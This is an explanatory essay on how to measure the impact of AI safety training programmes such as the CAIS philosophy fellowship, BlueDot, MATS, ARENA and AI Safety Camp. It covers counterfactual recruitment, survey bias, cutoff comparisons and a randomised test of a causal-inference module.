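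The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, ran a seven-month fellowship for philosophers in 2023. As part of it, Elliott Thornley wrote an essay arguing that an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable, an idea his shutdown proposal relies on. Two other fellows, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argued that AI agents built on language models may be safer than other kinds because they plan in ordinary language, which people can read. Most of the fellows, including Thornley, stayed in universities, and Goldstein moved to the University of Hong Kong. Robert Long instead set up Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies whether the welfare of AI systems matters.

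Many of these philosophers already had doctorates and publications, so they would have published something in 2023 anyway. A change of subject is better evidence of the fellowship's effect. Thornley had mostly written about population ethics, but within weeks of starting he was writing about AI agents. He must have already wanted to work on AI when he applied, though, and might have switched a year later without the fellowship. He later needed co-authors for his experiments, so organisers of similar fellowships could save time by inviting a few engineers from the start.

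The part-time *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* is an option for social scientists who can't take several months off. It takes about five hours a week, with nine weeks of readings and discussion and four weeks for a personal project.

### What the outcome figures mean

Suppose a fellowship reports that 80% of its 50 alumni, or 40 people, work in AI safety. If 60% of equally able applicants would have entered the field without the fellowship, then 30 of those 40 would be there anyway, and the programme added ten people. If it cost £1 million, it spent £25,000 for each alumnus in the field but £100,000 for each person it added.

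The ten might also have entered the field later without the programme. If each would have entered two years later, the programme added 20 years of work in total rather than ten whole careers. It may also have helped some of the other 30 enter the field sooner or do their jobs better, which the employment figure would not measure.

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* gives enough detail to do part of this calculation. BlueDot offered places to 342 people and judged that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 of them were, which is 36% (the report says 37%). Of the additional 105 people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plan, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be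 in AI safety without the course.

By BlueDot's own account, the course recruited at most about 20 people, or 6% of those it made offers to. At roughly £440 a student, that is about £7,500 per recruit, which would still be very cheap. However, ChatGPT appeared during those two years and the field grew quickly, so some of the 20 might have changed their plans anyway. BlueDot searched online for its alumni's jobs, and could have done the same, for comparison, for the 108 applicants who received no offer.

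MATS's figures raise a different problem, because it isn't always clear which alumni they include. In one announcement, MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In a version for a mailing list, it applies the 80% only to people who graduated before 2025. It's fair to leave out recent graduates, who need time to find work, but a reader who sees only the first version would think the figure covers all alumni.

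Surveys also miss people. Only 46% of alumni answered MATS's 2024 survey. If 80% of respondents to such a survey work in the field, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37% to 91%, depending on what the others are doing. In the same survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Those answers mean different things, so MATS should have reported them separately. The 30% who said they would have taken part without a stipend may have been keen enough that they might well have found another way into research.

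A job at an AI company isn't necessarily a safety job. MATS itself listed three alumni whose work made AI more capable, including one on the Anthropic team that does the initial training of models.

ARENA reports that 6 of its 26 participants in mid-2026 had full-time safety jobs lined up, but that all six had received their offers before the bootcamp began. Two others entered hiring processes as a direct result of attending. Participants' average rating of their own skill at testing language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of ten. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, so it could give a similar one at the end to check how much of that rise reflects real improvement.

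ARENA participants guessed that learning the four taught weeks alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks. They had just finished a course they enjoyed, so they may have overestimated. The differences between topics are more informative, because the same people made all the guesses. They estimated 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning and only 1.3 for the material on testing models, so someone studying the material at home should look for help mainly with reinforcement learning. One participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all, which a study partner could partly provide.

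Another way to judge a course is by what its students produce. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that half of BlueDot's participants completed a project and that 56% of submitted projects were of high quality. If everyone who completed a project submitted it, 28% of participants produced high-quality work, compared with about 15% in the previous round. The quality of a participant's project is better evidence of what they learned than a job title would be, but graders who knew which round a project came from might have graded the newer round more generously.

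Even when a programme recruits someone, it may add little if her employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. The programme could ask the hiring manager who else was on the shortlist and what would have happened if its graduate had not applied. MATS's interviews with employers suggest that the answer will vary with the job, since organisations find good managers harder to replace than junior researchers.

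### Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited 17 training programmes, including BlueDot, ARENA, MATS and PIBBSS, and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants. One of MATS's funders has evaluated the programme in detail but has not released the results. ML4Good, a bootcamp the audit did not cover, responded by publishing its own assessment and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next round.

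BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that BlueDot checked some rejected applications and concluded that it had probably missed good participants. BlueDot also found that 20% of its strongest participants had received only a neutral rating when they applied, compared with 25% of everyone on the course. The ratings were therefore a weak predictor of who would do well.

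If ratings are this noisy, they make admissions decisions harder but a programme's effect easier to measure. People just above the cutoff will be very similar to people just below it, so a later difference between them is probably due to the programme. A programme can make this comparison with old applications, because it already has the scores and can look up most people's jobs online, as long as it has a proper basis for using their data this way.

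AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time research projects, paid outsiders to assess it instead. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin used surveys and participants' later careers to estimate that 5–10% of participants became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. This claim is much more modest than those of most programmes, although the assessors had no comparison group either. They disclose that both directors of their firm had attended the camp.

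One organiser objected that the best three participants in a group of 15 may have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that a comparison at the cutoff leaves them out because they are never near it. The specialist answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither has data, and both could be right, because a programme could make little difference to whether its best fellow enters the field but a large difference to what she does there. A cutoff comparison is still a good guide to whether a programme should add places.

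Ryan Kidd of MATS opposed a lottery for places because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose the strongest applicants. Comparing past participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place avoids that problem, since the mentors have already made their choices.

Small samples are a more serious obstacle. Suppose 24 of 30 people just above the cutoff later work in AI safety, and 18 of 30 just below it. The difference is again 20 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43, so the programme may have had no effect. The programme would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Most programmes would have to combine several rounds or pool their data with others.

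### Testing a module on causal inference

An organiser can learn more, and sooner, about a single module than about a whole programme, because she can assign people to it at random without turning anyone away. Suppose she wants to know whether a two-day module on causal inference is worth including in a bootcamp:

1. Before the bootcamp starts, she writes a test and a marking scheme and publishes her plan with a date on it. The test consists of ten short reports of experiments on AI models. In one, a team switches off part of a model, refusals of dangerous requests fall from 90% to 60%, and the team concludes that this part contains the rule for refusing. A good answer asks what happens when the team switches off a random part of the same size. A few of the reports should be sound, so that students who object to everything lose marks.
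2. She draws lots. Half the participants take causal inference, and the other half take an equally long module on something else they want, such as red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. Both halves sit the tests for both modules, so each serves as the comparison group for the other. Until then, people should only work in pairs within their own half, or they will teach each other.
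3. She waits at least a week and gives the test without mentioning causal inference. A researcher reading a colleague's results gets no such reminder.
4. She removes names and groups from the answers and gives them to two graders who taught neither module. If the graders often disagree, she needs a clearer marking scheme.
5. A year later, new graders read what people from both halves have written, again without knowing who took which module. They check whether each causal claim has evidence for it and whether the writer states what it assumes.

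With 15 people in each half, she could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about one standard deviation. With four rounds, she could detect an effect of about half a standard deviation. Her analysis should include everyone the draw assigned to a module, even those who left early, because the people who drop out of a difficult module are often those it helped least.

If the causal inference group does better on the test but writes no more carefully a year later, the students can probably find flaws when asked but don't look for them in their own work. The organiser could then replace some of the exercises with a session in which students write down the assumptions behind their own project and test one of them, and run the comparison again.
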